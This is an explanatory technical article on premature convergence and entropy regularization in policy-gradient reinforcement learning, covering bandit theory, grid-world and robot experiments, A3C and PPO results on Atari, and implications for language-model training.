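# Premature convergence and entropy regularization in deep reinforcement learning, and what carries over to language models

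## How a reinforcement learner can settle too early

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models.

A program that learns from its own trials can stop trying new behaviours too soon. It finds one that scores tolerably, starts choosing it almost every time, and from then on collects almost no evidence about the others, including any that would have scored better. Researchers call this premature convergence. The usual remedy is entropy regularization, which adds a small bonus to the program's reward for keeping its choices random. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*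 (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. The method is widely used and adds little computation. On some problems it lets training succeed where it would otherwise fail, but on others it changes nothing or makes the result worse.

### Policies, returns and advantages

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some situation, called a state, where it chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from some point on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. In the simplest problems, called bandits after the slot machine, the agent makes one choice in a single state and receives one reward, so the return is just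 that reward. Much of the clean theory is about bandits.

When the list of actions is finite, the policy is nearly always a softmax policy. A neural network (or a table, in a toy problem) outputs one real number per action, the logit θ(a), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one logit by 1 and leaving the others unchanged multiplies that action's odds by about 2.7. No probability reaches zero, though it can get close enough to make no practical difference.

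Policy gradient methods compute, for each adjustable number in the policy, how much the expected return would rise if that number rose slightly, and then move all the numbers in the favourable direction. For a softmax policy on a bandit, Mei and colleagues give the exact gradient in one short line. Write r(a) for the reward of action a and J for the policy's average reward. The gradient on the logit of action a is then

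π(a) · (r(a) − J)

The bracket is the advantage, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average in the same state. For problems with many states, Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, define the advantage as the return expected after taking the action minus the return expected from the state. The gradient is then also multiplied by how often the policy visits the state. An action therefore influences the update in proportion to how often the policy already reaches the state and picks the action there, and this is the main cause of premature convergence.

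Training is on-policy when the agent learns from data that its current policy generated, and off-policy when the data come from another source, such as an older version of the policy, a more random policy, or a human player. Off-policy data need a correction because they contain too many of the actions that the other policy takes more often than the current one. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the other policy.

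### Entropy, KL divergence and language models

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A 50/50 choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 99/1 choice has 0.056, and a choice with a certain outcome has zero. The highest possible entropy for K actions is log K, which occurs when all K are equally likely.

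The KL divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and its value depends on their order. The divergence of a 99/1 policy from a 50/50 policy is 0.637 nats, but in the reverse direction it is 1.614 nats. The first figure is also the difference between the two policies' entropies (0.693 − 0.056). In general, a policy's KL divergence from uniformly random choice is the maximum possible entropy minus the policy's own entropy, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising this divergence.

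These terms apply to language models with little adjustment. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action as the next token. The reward is zero until the model emits its end-of-text token, when the whole response receives its score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 32,000 to 128,000 available actions per step, with no discounting. The maximum entropy is therefore between 10 and 12 nats per token.

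For a language model, "policy entropy" usually means the average entropy per token across its responses, which is how *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it. At 0.056 nats per token, the model is close to certain at every step, but over 500 tokens the entropy adds up to 28 nats, as much as an even choice among about a trillion responses. The more important difference from a game-playing agent is that the agent typically starts with random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with a policy that pretraining on human text has already made strong.

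### Why rare actions stay rare

An on-policy learner sees only the results of actions its own policy takes. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces plateaus in training to this coupling between an agent's behaviour and its future data. Suppose a learner draws ten samples for each update. An action with a probability of 5% is missing from 60% of the batches, one at 1% is missing from 90%, and one at 0.1% is missing from 99%. A batch without the action holds no evidence in its favour, and any actions that become more probable after that batch take part of their gain from the missing action's probability.

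*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the feedback into one equation. With p for the probabilities of two outcomes i and j and A for their advantages,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its current probability, so when two outcomes have equal, positive advantages, the more likely one grows faster and the gap between them widens. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that as a softmax policy puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. The paper applies this result to a language model that can solve a task, fall back or make an error. If the model has learned always to fall back, it receives almost no gradient towards solving anything.

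*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) used bandits to measure how often a learner settles too early. Practical algorithms subtract a number, the baseline, from each reward, and when the baseline is close to the policy's average reward, the result estimates the advantage. In one test, one arm gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. The baseline was −1, so even the worthless arm produced a positive result each time the learner pulled it. The learner used natural policy gradient, a variant that, for a softmax policy, divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. Over 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs committed to the worthless arm, with more failures at larger step sizes.

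That baseline was deliberately bad, but Chung and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with three arms that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the worst arm about 88% of the time and the best arm under 1% of the time. They compared a higher and a lower baseline, chosen so that the updates were equally noisy. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 arm, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best arm, though more slowly. So noise alone does not explain why runs get stuck; it matters whether sampling a mediocre action makes that action more likely. Every run also reached the best arm when the baseline was the policy's average reward, which is what most practitioners use, so ordinary practice avoids the crudest version of the problem. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that some fast variants of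 policy gradient can settle permanently on a worse action, while the plain version almost surely escapes eventually.

Chung and colleagues also prove that a bandit learner can avoid this problem by collecting its data off-policy, with a sampling policy that never lets any action become too rare. Mixing a little uniform randomness into every choice is enough. This method works poorly for language models because the importance weight for a long response is a product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios. Han and Hu warn that a few samples with huge weights can then dominate the estimate. Language-model training is already slightly off-policy, because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, or runs an older copy of it. But actions that are rare under the current policy are mostly rare under a near-copy of it too,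 so this kind of off-policy data does little to bring them back.

### Three actions, worked through

Sampling makes the problem worse, but a milder form occurs even without sampling. Suppose a bandit has three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the policy currently chooses them with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Its average reward is J = 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.77. The learner knows all the rewards and computes the gradient exactly.

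| | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Current probability | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Gradient on the logit, reward only | +0.0115 | +0.0270 | −0.0385 |
| Gradient on the logit, entropy bonus with τ = 0.1 | +0.0245 | +0.0010 | −0.0255 |
| Probability at the optimum with the bonus | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00004 |

When the update uses reward alone, the second-best action's logit rises more than twice as fast as the best action's. Its advantage is only 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the best action, but it is eighteen times as probable. Since probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, the best action's probability falls even though its logit rises.

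The worst action is what makes this possible. Its 5% drags the average down to 0.77, just below 0.8, and so gives the second-best action a positive advantage. Move that 5% to the second-best action and the average becomes 0.81; the second-best action now has a negative advantage and starts to lose ground. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the effect self-trapping. When the policy is close to certain of the second-best of three actions, the best one gains faster only if

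π(best)/π(worst) ≥ (r(second) − r(worst)) / (2 · (r(best) − r(second)))

For these rewards, the threshold on the right-hand side is 2, and the policy's ratio is 1. The threshold rises as the rewards of the two good actions get closer.

With exact gradients, the setback is temporary. The worst action keeps losing probability until the ratio passes the threshold and the best action's probability starts to rise, though this can take a long time. Mei and colleagues ran exact policy gradient on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with 94% of the probability on the worst action. When the best action started with 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped those two figures, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

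With an entropy bonus, the learner maximises J + τH, where the temperature τ sets the weight on entropy. The gradient is the same as if the reward for each action were r(a) − τ log π(a) instead of r(a). With τ = 0.1, this adds 0.30 to the reward for an action with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 for an action at 0.90. The policy's average reward, including these additions, rises to 0.809. The best action's gradient becomes 0.05 × (1.30 − 0.809), or about +0.0245, and the second-best action's becomes 0.90 × (0.8105 − 0.809), or about +0.001, so the best action now gains on the second-best from the first step.

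The learner did not have to try the best action to get this effect. The supplement depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so it reaches every action in any state the agent visits, regardless of how good the action is. The worst action received the same 0.30, and its gradient rose from −0.0385 to −0.0255. Mei and colleagues make the related point that entropy encourages exploration without accounting for what the learner is still uncertain about, so it does not really solve the exploration problem.

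There is also a price. The policy that maximises J + τH is not the one that always takes the best action. It is the softmax of the rewards divided by the temperature:

π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/τ)

At τ = 0.1, the policy chooses the best action about 88% of the time and the second-best about 12%, for an expected reward of 0.976 out of a possible 1. Cen and Chi give a general upper bound on the loss in reward, which for a bandit with K actions is τ log K. The bound here is 0.110, well above the actual loss of 0.024.

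A smaller τ sacrifices less reward, but it may be too weak to prevent premature convergence. In this example, the best action gains more than the second-best early on only when τ exceeds about 0.04. At τ = 0.01, the second-best action still gains more, by +0.0244 to +0.0128. Too large a τ is worse than none, because at τ = 1 the optimum of the regularized objective earns 0.757, less than the 0.77 the policy earned at the start. The useful range depends on the gaps between the rewards and on the starting policy, and it is usually unclear in advance how large the gaps are or how bad the starting policy is. Lowering τ during training can help, but someone still has to decide when to lower it.

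The timing of an entropy bonus also matters, because the bonus is much better at keeping a policy away from near-certainty than at bringing it back. Suppose the same learner has already drifted to (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) before anyone adds the bonus. The supplement for the best action is now larger, at 0.69, but it is still multiplied by the action's probability. The gradient on that logit is therefore about +0.0009, some 27 times weaker than before.

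The entropy bonus is one of three related tools. It adds τ times the policy's entropy, in the states the agent visits, to the training objective. A maximum-entropy objective counts the entropy at every future step as part of the return, so the agent plans for it. On a bandit, which has no future steps, the two methods are equivalent. A KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the pretrained one, so it pulls the policy towards behaviour that already makes sense rather than towards uniform randomness.

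### Three reasons for a flat score

All three tools affect how concentrated the policy is, but a score can stop rising even when the policy is not too concentrated.

An agent may seem stuck because it has never received a reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this case in GRPO, a common training method for language models that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. The policy then fails to improve on that prompt because it has no signal to learn from, not because it has converged too early.

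Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, produced this failure on purpose. They asked a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, which it never solved by chance. They tried four training methods: a plain one, one that assigns credit to individual steps, one that rewards partial progress, and one that encourages varied answers. The model's success rate stayed at zero with all four. On a smaller graph, where the model began with about 20% success, all four worked. The model began to solve the large graph when they mixed easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, into the training data without changing the algorithm.

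The easy graphs were added to fix a different failure, but not all of them helped. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model often checked two branches and then answered, which solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Training reward stalled near 0.5, which looks much like premature convergence.

An entropy bonus is a poor remedy for missing rewards. If all rewards are zero, the bonus is the only term left in the gradient, and it pushes the policy towards choosing actions uniformly at random. This does little harm to an agent that started out random, but a language model would lose its ability to write sentences. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, therefore advises anyone with a flat solve rate to check first whether the task is within reach.

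A score can also level off because the agent has learned the task. Cen and Chi point out that without an entropy term, the optimal policy takes the best action in each state. Its entropy is therefore zero wherever the best action is unique, so successful learning lowers entropy. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish natural from premature convergence because a low-entropy policy can be correct and a high-entropy one can produce varied but useless output. They avoid the term "entropy collapse" because it names the symptom.

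Premature convergence, the remaining case, combines low entropy with a score below what the agent could have learned to reach. It is hard to recognize because no chart shows what the agent could have reached, and it can even be mistaken for a failure to find any reward. Chung and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the lowest of their baselines, the agent's entropy fell quickly and it got stuck on a policy that reached no goal, for a return of zero. An agent that had never come across a goal would also have had a return of zero, but nothing would have pushed its entropy down.

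Entropy helps distinguish an agent that has settled on a policy from an untrained one, but it cannot show whether that policy is a good one. Checking that requires another training attempt to see whether a better score was available. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a language model to carry out long web investigations, builds this check into the training run. Its monitor raises an alarm only when entropy has dropped sharply and the task score has levelled off, though a policy that had finished learning could trigger the same alarm. The system then returns to a checkpoint from before the drop and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The resumed run improved past the old plateau, so the original run had settled too early. Because two settings changed at once, the result does not show how much of the gain came from the entropy bonus.

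## A small grid world: getting stuck with a perfect gradient

The learner in the three-action example knew every reward and still lost ground before it recovered. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that also knows every reward but has to make several decisions in a row. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 5×5 grid and can move in four directions. The bottom left corner holds a good reward and the top right corner a worse one, so the best policy is to keep going down and the second-best is to keep going right.

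Because the researchers knew the rules of the grid, they could compute the gradient exactly, by summing over all states and actions instead of averaging over sampled attempts. About 25% of random starting policies still ended at the worse reward. The researchers then used a maximum-entropy objective and lowered the temperature τ during training. With suitable settings, no run ended at the worse reward.

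An exact gradient uses no data, so entropy cannot have helped here by making the agent explore and gather more varied data, which is the usual explanation. Ahmed and colleagues argue that entropy can help only by making the gradient estimates less noisy or by changing the shape of the function that the agent is maximizing. Since the gradient on the grid had no noise, their argument implies that entropy helped by changing the function's shape.

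A policy can get stuck even with perfect information. Suppose it has come to prefer going right, and goes down with a probability of 1% in every cell. It then reaches the better corner by moving down four times in a row about once in 100 million attempts. The exact gradient weights that outcome by its probability, so the outcome contributes almost nothing to the update.

### Flat ground and a valley

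Ahmed and colleagues used two probes to examine the landscape, which is the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters.

The first probe measures how the return changes around a single policy. It moves the parameters the same small distance forwards and backwards along a random direction and records the change in return for each move. The difference between the two changes measures the slope in that direction, and their sum measures the curvature. If both changes are negative in every direction, the policy is at a local maximum. If both are close to zero, the return is locally flat.

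Around the policy that always goes right, the slope was negligible and the curvature slightly negative, and none of the sampled directions improved the return. Gradient ascent makes almost no progress from such a point. When entropy was added to the objective, many directions improved it.

That finding means little by itself, because any step towards randomness raises the entropy term, whether or not it leads anywhere useful. The second probe therefore measures the return along a straight line between the parameters of the two solutions. Without entropy, the line crossed a sharp valley. This makes sense on a grid, because an agent that flipped a coin at each step to choose between right and down would make four moves in the same direction only one time in eight, and would otherwise miss both corners. With entropy in the objective and a minimum probability for every action, the valley was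 replaced by a smooth path, which for some settings rose all the way to the better solution.

The probes are suggestive but limited. Two peaks that look separate on a straight line may be connected by a curved ridge. Drawing that line also required knowing where the better solution was, information that gradient ascent doesn't use. Random directions can miss a rare way up when a model has many parameters; the models in this study had hundreds, far fewer than a modern neural network. The drop in failures from 25% to zero is stronger evidence that entropy helped, and the probes offer a plausible reason why.

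### Two robots that benefited and one that did not

Ahmed and colleagues looked for the same effect in three simulated robots that learn to move forwards: Hopper, which has one leg, Walker2d, which has two, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional model of a running animal. Here they had to estimate the gradient from samples, so they used large batches to reduce the noise. The policy drew each action from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ, which let them set the entropy directly, without a bonus. They turned the randomness off when they scored the finished policies.

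On Hopper and Walker2d, more random policies learned faster and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of policies trained with σ = 0.1. On HalfCheetah, the speedup was smaller and depended more on the random seed, and every value of σ led to a similar final reward. With five runs per setting, the study has little statistical power to detect smaller differences.

Part of the gain on the first two robots came from larger steps. The best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times the best at σ = 0.1. A constant learning rate has to be small enough for the most sharply curved part of the optimization path. On Hopper, the curvature varied widely along the path when σ was low and much less when σ was high. On HalfCheetah, σ barely affected this variation.

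The researchers also examined a poor solution on Hopper. With no randomness, the objective curved downwards in about 85% of the sampled directions, as it would near a peak. At σ = 1, nearly all the curvature was indistinguishable from sampling noise, and the objective rose all the way along a straight line from the poor solution to a good one. They found similar paths for other pairs of solutions on Hopper and Walker2d, though not for all, and found none on HalfCheetah.

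Ahmed and colleagues were surprised that robots with such similar mechanics gave such different results, and point out that they would have drawn a different conclusion about entropy from Hopper and Walker2d alone. The HalfCheetah results also don't fit the exploration explanation well, because the least random policies did about as well there as the most random ones.

### Why a guarantee does not prevent a stuck run

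A year later, Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, a softmax policy always converges to the best policy, as long as training can begin in any state. This seems to contradict the grid experiment, but the theorem does not strictly apply there, because every attempt begins in the same corner. Even where the theorem does apply, a run can stay stuck for any practical length of time.

For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the shortfall in reward after t steps is

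shortfall ≤ 5 / (c² · t)

where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action at any point in training. This is a rate of O(1/t), which means that a tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many steps. With three actions and a uniform starting policy, c is 1/3, and the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after 4,500 steps. If the best action's probability drops to 0.001 along the way, the same formula requires 500 million steps. Both runs converge at a rate of O(1/t).

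The probability c matters because the gradient shrinks with it. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the policy chooses the best action 0.2% of the time and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two, its expected reward is nearly 1 below the maximum, yet the length of the gradient is only about 0.0024. The gradient is never exactly zero, so the policy does eventually escape, but it moves too slowly for anyone watching the run to notice.

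With entropy regularization at a fixed τ, the shortfall decreases as O(e^−t), so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of what is left. Mei and colleagues also prove that plain policy gradient cannot match this rate at any learning rate up to 1, because its shortfall eventually stays above a multiple of 1/t. Without regularization, the best policy is deterministic, and a softmax policy becomes deterministic only when the differences between its logits are infinite, so the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches it. The entropy-regularized optimum gives every action some probability, so the differences between its logits are finite.

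This faster convergence has two drawbacks. The first is the bias towards randomness seen in the three-action example, which can reduce the return more when there are many steps. Cen and Chi's upper bound on the loss becomes τ log K / (1 − γ) in such problems. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 139τ, although returns can also be a hundred times larger than in a bandit.

The second drawback is that the "fixed fraction" can be tiny, because it is proportional to τ and to the smallest probability of any action. Mei and colleagues' upper bound on the number of steps needed to make the best action the most likely one grows as e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and more than 10^43 at τ = 0.01. Real runs may be far quicker, but the faster theoretical rate does not guarantee a fast run when τ is small.

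Problems with many states can be much worse. In a bandit, starting from a uniform policy is safe, because the best action's probability then only ever rises. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that this safety disappears when decisions depend on each other. They construct a problem with at most three actions per state, and give the learner exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and an equal chance of starting in every state. To bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, it needs at least

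(a/η) · |S|^(2^(b/(1−γ)))

steps, where η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and a and b are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to plan.

The construction is a chain of states in which learning at one state has to wait for learning at others. The number of steps each key state takes is at least about the number taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one key state took 1,000 steps, every second state after it would take at least about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

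Li and colleagues designed this example as a worst case. Their theorem also requires a number of states proportional to (1 − γ)^−6, which is 10^12 at γ = 0.99 even before multiplying by another constant. It shows that convergence in the limit does not rule out this behavior, though not that ordinary problems behave this way. Convergence in the limit only guarantees that a run will succeed if it continues for long enough, and a real run must stop at some point. The grid is more worrying because nobody designed it as a worst case, and a quarter of the starting policies still failed.

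Natural policy gradient, the variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, avoids this slowness when gradients are exact. The number of steps it needs does not depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO, a widely used algorithm built on similar ideas. But the same large updates cause problems when the agent has to learn from samples.

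### Bad luck with sampled actions

When the gradient is estimated from sampled actions, the first few samples can determine the outcome. Chung and colleagues call an update committal if it tends to make the action the agent just took more likely, regardless of how good that action was. Whether such updates trap the learner permanently depends on how quickly the other actions become rare.

Suppose a bandit learner draws the best arm with a probability of 10%, and each draw of the other arm halves that probability. The chance that the learner never draws the best arm is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If the probability instead falls more slowly, as 0.1/t on draw t, the learner is certain to draw the best arm eventually, but there is still a 23% chance that it has not done so after a million draws.

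*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) formalizes this as the committal rate. If the learner draws the same action forever, the committal rate is the largest α for which the combined probability of all the other actions falls at least as fast as 1/t^α. *Small steps no more* (2025) notes that under plain policy gradient this probability cannot fall faster than about 1/t, because each update to the sampled action's logit includes the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks the update as the policy approaches certainty. Natural policy gradient does not slow down in this way, so the probability of the other actions can fall exponentially, as in the halving example.

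The choice of baseline, the number subtracted from each reward, can prevent premature convergence. Practitioners usually choose a baseline to reduce noise, but Chung and colleagues prove that on one three-armed bandit, natural policy gradient with the least noisy baseline has a positive probability of settling on a worse arm, while a noisier baseline leads to the best arm with certainty. The least noisy baseline can be lower than the second-best arm's reward, and then each draw of that arm makes it more likely to be drawn again. With a baseline between the two highest rewards, drawing any arm makes the best arm more likely.

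Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that the ordinary choice, the policy's own average reward, can also ensure that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy, at least when each action always gives the same reward. The other remedy is to sample from a more random policy. Chung and colleagues show that this works even if the minimum sampling probability shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

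Plain policy gradient has stronger guarantees. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that it converges to the best arm with probability 1 at a constant learning rate, if that rate is small enough for the particular problem. *Small steps no more* extended the result to any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward.

The main step in the proof shows that the learner cannot keep drawing only one arm forever. If it did, its updates would shrink so quickly that every logit would stay finite. Every arm would then keep a probability above some fixed minimum, so the learner would have to draw the others again, which contradicts the assumption. The learner therefore keeps drawing at least two arms, and further argument shows that it converges to the best one.

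This guarantee also holds only in the limit. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* describes the result as "weak" exploration and leaves open whether the method can be improved to explore well in a limited time. Chung and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient converges on their two-armed bandit, but when they ran it with a negative baseline, it could still stay stuck near the worse arm.

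### Lowering the entropy weight

If entropy helps a policy escape a bad region but biases the final result, the natural plan is to start with a large τ and then reduce it, as Ahmed and colleagues did on the grid. Proving that this works has been surprisingly difficult, even for bandits.

Mei and colleagues analysed two versions with exact gradients. In the first, the learner uses entropy regularization until the best action is the most likely one, then turns it off. From that point the best action has a probability of at least 1/K, so a poor starting policy no longer affects the bound. In the proof, the timing of the switch depends on the gap between the two highest rewards, which a learner would not know. They suggest instead switching when the policy stops changing.

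The second version reduces τ gradually, in proportion to 1/log t. They obtained only a partial result for it, because their proof of fast convergence requires every action's probability to stay above some minimum, and the probabilities of all the worse actions go to zero if the method succeeds. They conjecture that gradual reduction can beat the O(1/t) rate, and their simulations support this, but they left the general case open.

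Sampling adds further difficulties. The entropy term, −τ log π(a), grows without limit as an action becomes rare, so a single sample can produce a huge update. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021) prove in *Beyond Exact Gradients* that the variance of the gradient estimates nevertheless stays bounded. Their method starts with large batches, to keep noise from pushing the policy far from the optimum, and switches to small ones near the optimum, where the curvature from the entropy term keeps the policy from drifting away. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ding and colleagues also caution that the advantages proved for exact gradients may not hold when gradients are estimated from samples.

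Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024) came closer to a practical method in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*. Their algorithm lowers the entropy weight in several stages and does not require knowing the gap between rewards. Under some additional assumptions, they prove that it converges to the best policy, reaching an error of ε after roughly 1/ε steps with exact gradients and 1/ε³ with sampled ones.

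Those rates are no better than the ones Lu and colleagues prove without entropy. Their plain method also takes about 1/ε steps with exact gradients, and with samples it ranges from 1/ε to 1/ε³, depending on how well the initial learning rate suits the problem. They acknowledge that they do not prove a theoretical advantage for entropy. In their experiments, entropy made the algorithms more robust to bad starting policies, and it had helped with those on the grid too.

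## A3C on Atari games: the entropy bonus and what it did not fix

The entropy bonus was in use long before there were proofs about it. *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991) used variants of REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, to optimize several test functions. One variant, which also maximized entropy, performed especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

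In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) added an entropy bonus to A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), crediting Williams and Peng. A3C trains a neural network to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It beat a human tester on more than half of the games but, even with the bonus, learned almost nothing on a few others.

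### How A3C works

The network has two outputs. One is a softmax policy over the joystick actions, and the other is V(s), an estimate of the return from the current state. Sixteen threads on an ordinary processor each play their own copy of the game, and each thread repeats four steps:

1. Copy the latest version of the shared network.
2. Play five actions sampled from the policy, or fewer if the game ends.
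3. Estimate the advantage of each action.
4. Compute a gradient and apply it to the shared network, without waiting for the other threads.

At any moment the threads are in different parts of the game, so together they produce more varied data than a single player would. This keeps training stable without the store of past experience that earlier methods relied on.

The advantage estimate compares what happened with what the network expected:

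A = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

Here k is the number of actions left in the batch of five, and γ is 0.99. Suppose the network estimated a return of 2.0 from the first state. The agent then collected a single reward of 1, on its third action, and finished the batch in a state with an estimated value of 1.5. The first action's advantage is 0.98 + 1.43 − 2.0, or about 0.41, so the update makes that action more likely.

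With the entropy bonus, the full update for each action is

∇ log π(a_t|s_t) · A + τ ∇H(π(s_t))

Entropy in later states plays no part, because A contains only game rewards and estimates of them.

Mnih and colleagues set τ to 0.01 on Atari, which makes the bonus weak. Under the exp(r/τ) rule from the three-action example, with estimated returns in place of rewards, an action with a return 0.1 higher than another's can become e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. Atari agents usually train on rewards limited to between −1 and 1, so 0.1 is not a large difference. The bonus therefore does little to raise the probability of an action whose return the network estimates, perhaps wrongly, to be somewhat lower.

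For simulated robots, whose actions come from a bell curve, the bonus rewards a wider curve. The weight there was 0.0001.

### High scores and no test of the bonus

Mnih and colleagues reported scores on 57 games, scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. After four days of training, A3C with a recurrent memory had a mean score of 623.0% and a median of 112.6%. The best earlier method in their comparison, Prioritized DQN, had a mean of 463.6% after eight days on a graphics processor. Prioritized DQN had a higher median, 127.6%, so A3C's lead in the mean came from very high scores on some games.

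Mnih and colleagues state that the entropy term improved exploration by discouraging premature convergence. They report no run without it, so their results don't show how much it contributed. When they tuned A3C's settings for the 57 games, they searched over the learning rate and a limit on gradient size, but not the entropy weight. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) say in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that A3C needs an entropy term to produce any sensible results, but they don't report a comparison either. I would give both groups' claims some weight even without a comparison, because they had run the algorithm many times.

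Hare's master's thesis, *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), did vary the entropy weight. He trained A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, with 50 random combinations of learning rate and entropy weight, with the entropy weight ranging from 0.001 to 1. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, many entropy weights worked and the learning rate mattered more. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, no combination earned any score.

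### Three games where A3C learned almost nothing

The main rivals to A3C were DQN (deep Q-network) and its variants. These predict the return of every action and usually take the action with the highest prediction, but act at random a set fraction of the time. Three games from the results of Mnih and colleagues show large gaps:

| | Freeway | Kangaroo | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 25.8 | 2,696 | 475.6 |
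| Double DQN | 28.8 | 11,204 | 1,216.6 |
| Dueling Double DQN | 0.2 | 10,334 | 2,077.4 |
| A3C, one day | 0.1 | 106 | −82.2 |
| A3C, four days | 0.1 | 94 | −82.5 |
| A3C with memory, four days | 0.1 | 125 | −82.5 |

Three more days of training made no difference. Mnih and colleagues also tested A3C with 50 learning rates and random initializations, and almost no runs with a good learning rate scored zero. But they used five other games, so that test does not cover these failures.

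Dueling Double DQN, a value-based method, also failed on Freeway, scoring 0.2. Some policy gradient methods avoid this failure. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compared A2C with PPO, which limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. After 40 million frames, PPO scored 32.5 on Freeway, compared with 0.0 for A2C, 9,928.7 on Kangaroo, compared with 45.3, and 758.3 on Enduro, compared with 0.0.

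PPO's entropy weight was 0.01, the same as A3C's, so a stronger bonus cannot explain why PPO succeeded where A3C failed. It could still explain PPO's advantage over A2C, because Schulman and colleagues do not give A2C's entropy weight. PPO also collects 128 steps from each actor before an update, instead of five, and uses each batch several times. Any of these differences could matter. PPO's advantage may also be fragile, since Hare expected it to beat A2C on Freeway, but in his runs it did not.

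### Settled too early, or never rewarded?

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the far side. Bellemare and colleagues class the game as hard to explore, with sparse rewards. The chicken can cross if the player just keeps pressing up, as they show with a scripted policy that alternates between waiting and pressing up for 250,000 frames at a time. Random movements up and down mostly cancel out, so a random policy rarely scores, while a nearly deterministic one can. Until the agent finds a reward, an entropy bonus pushes it towards the random policy.

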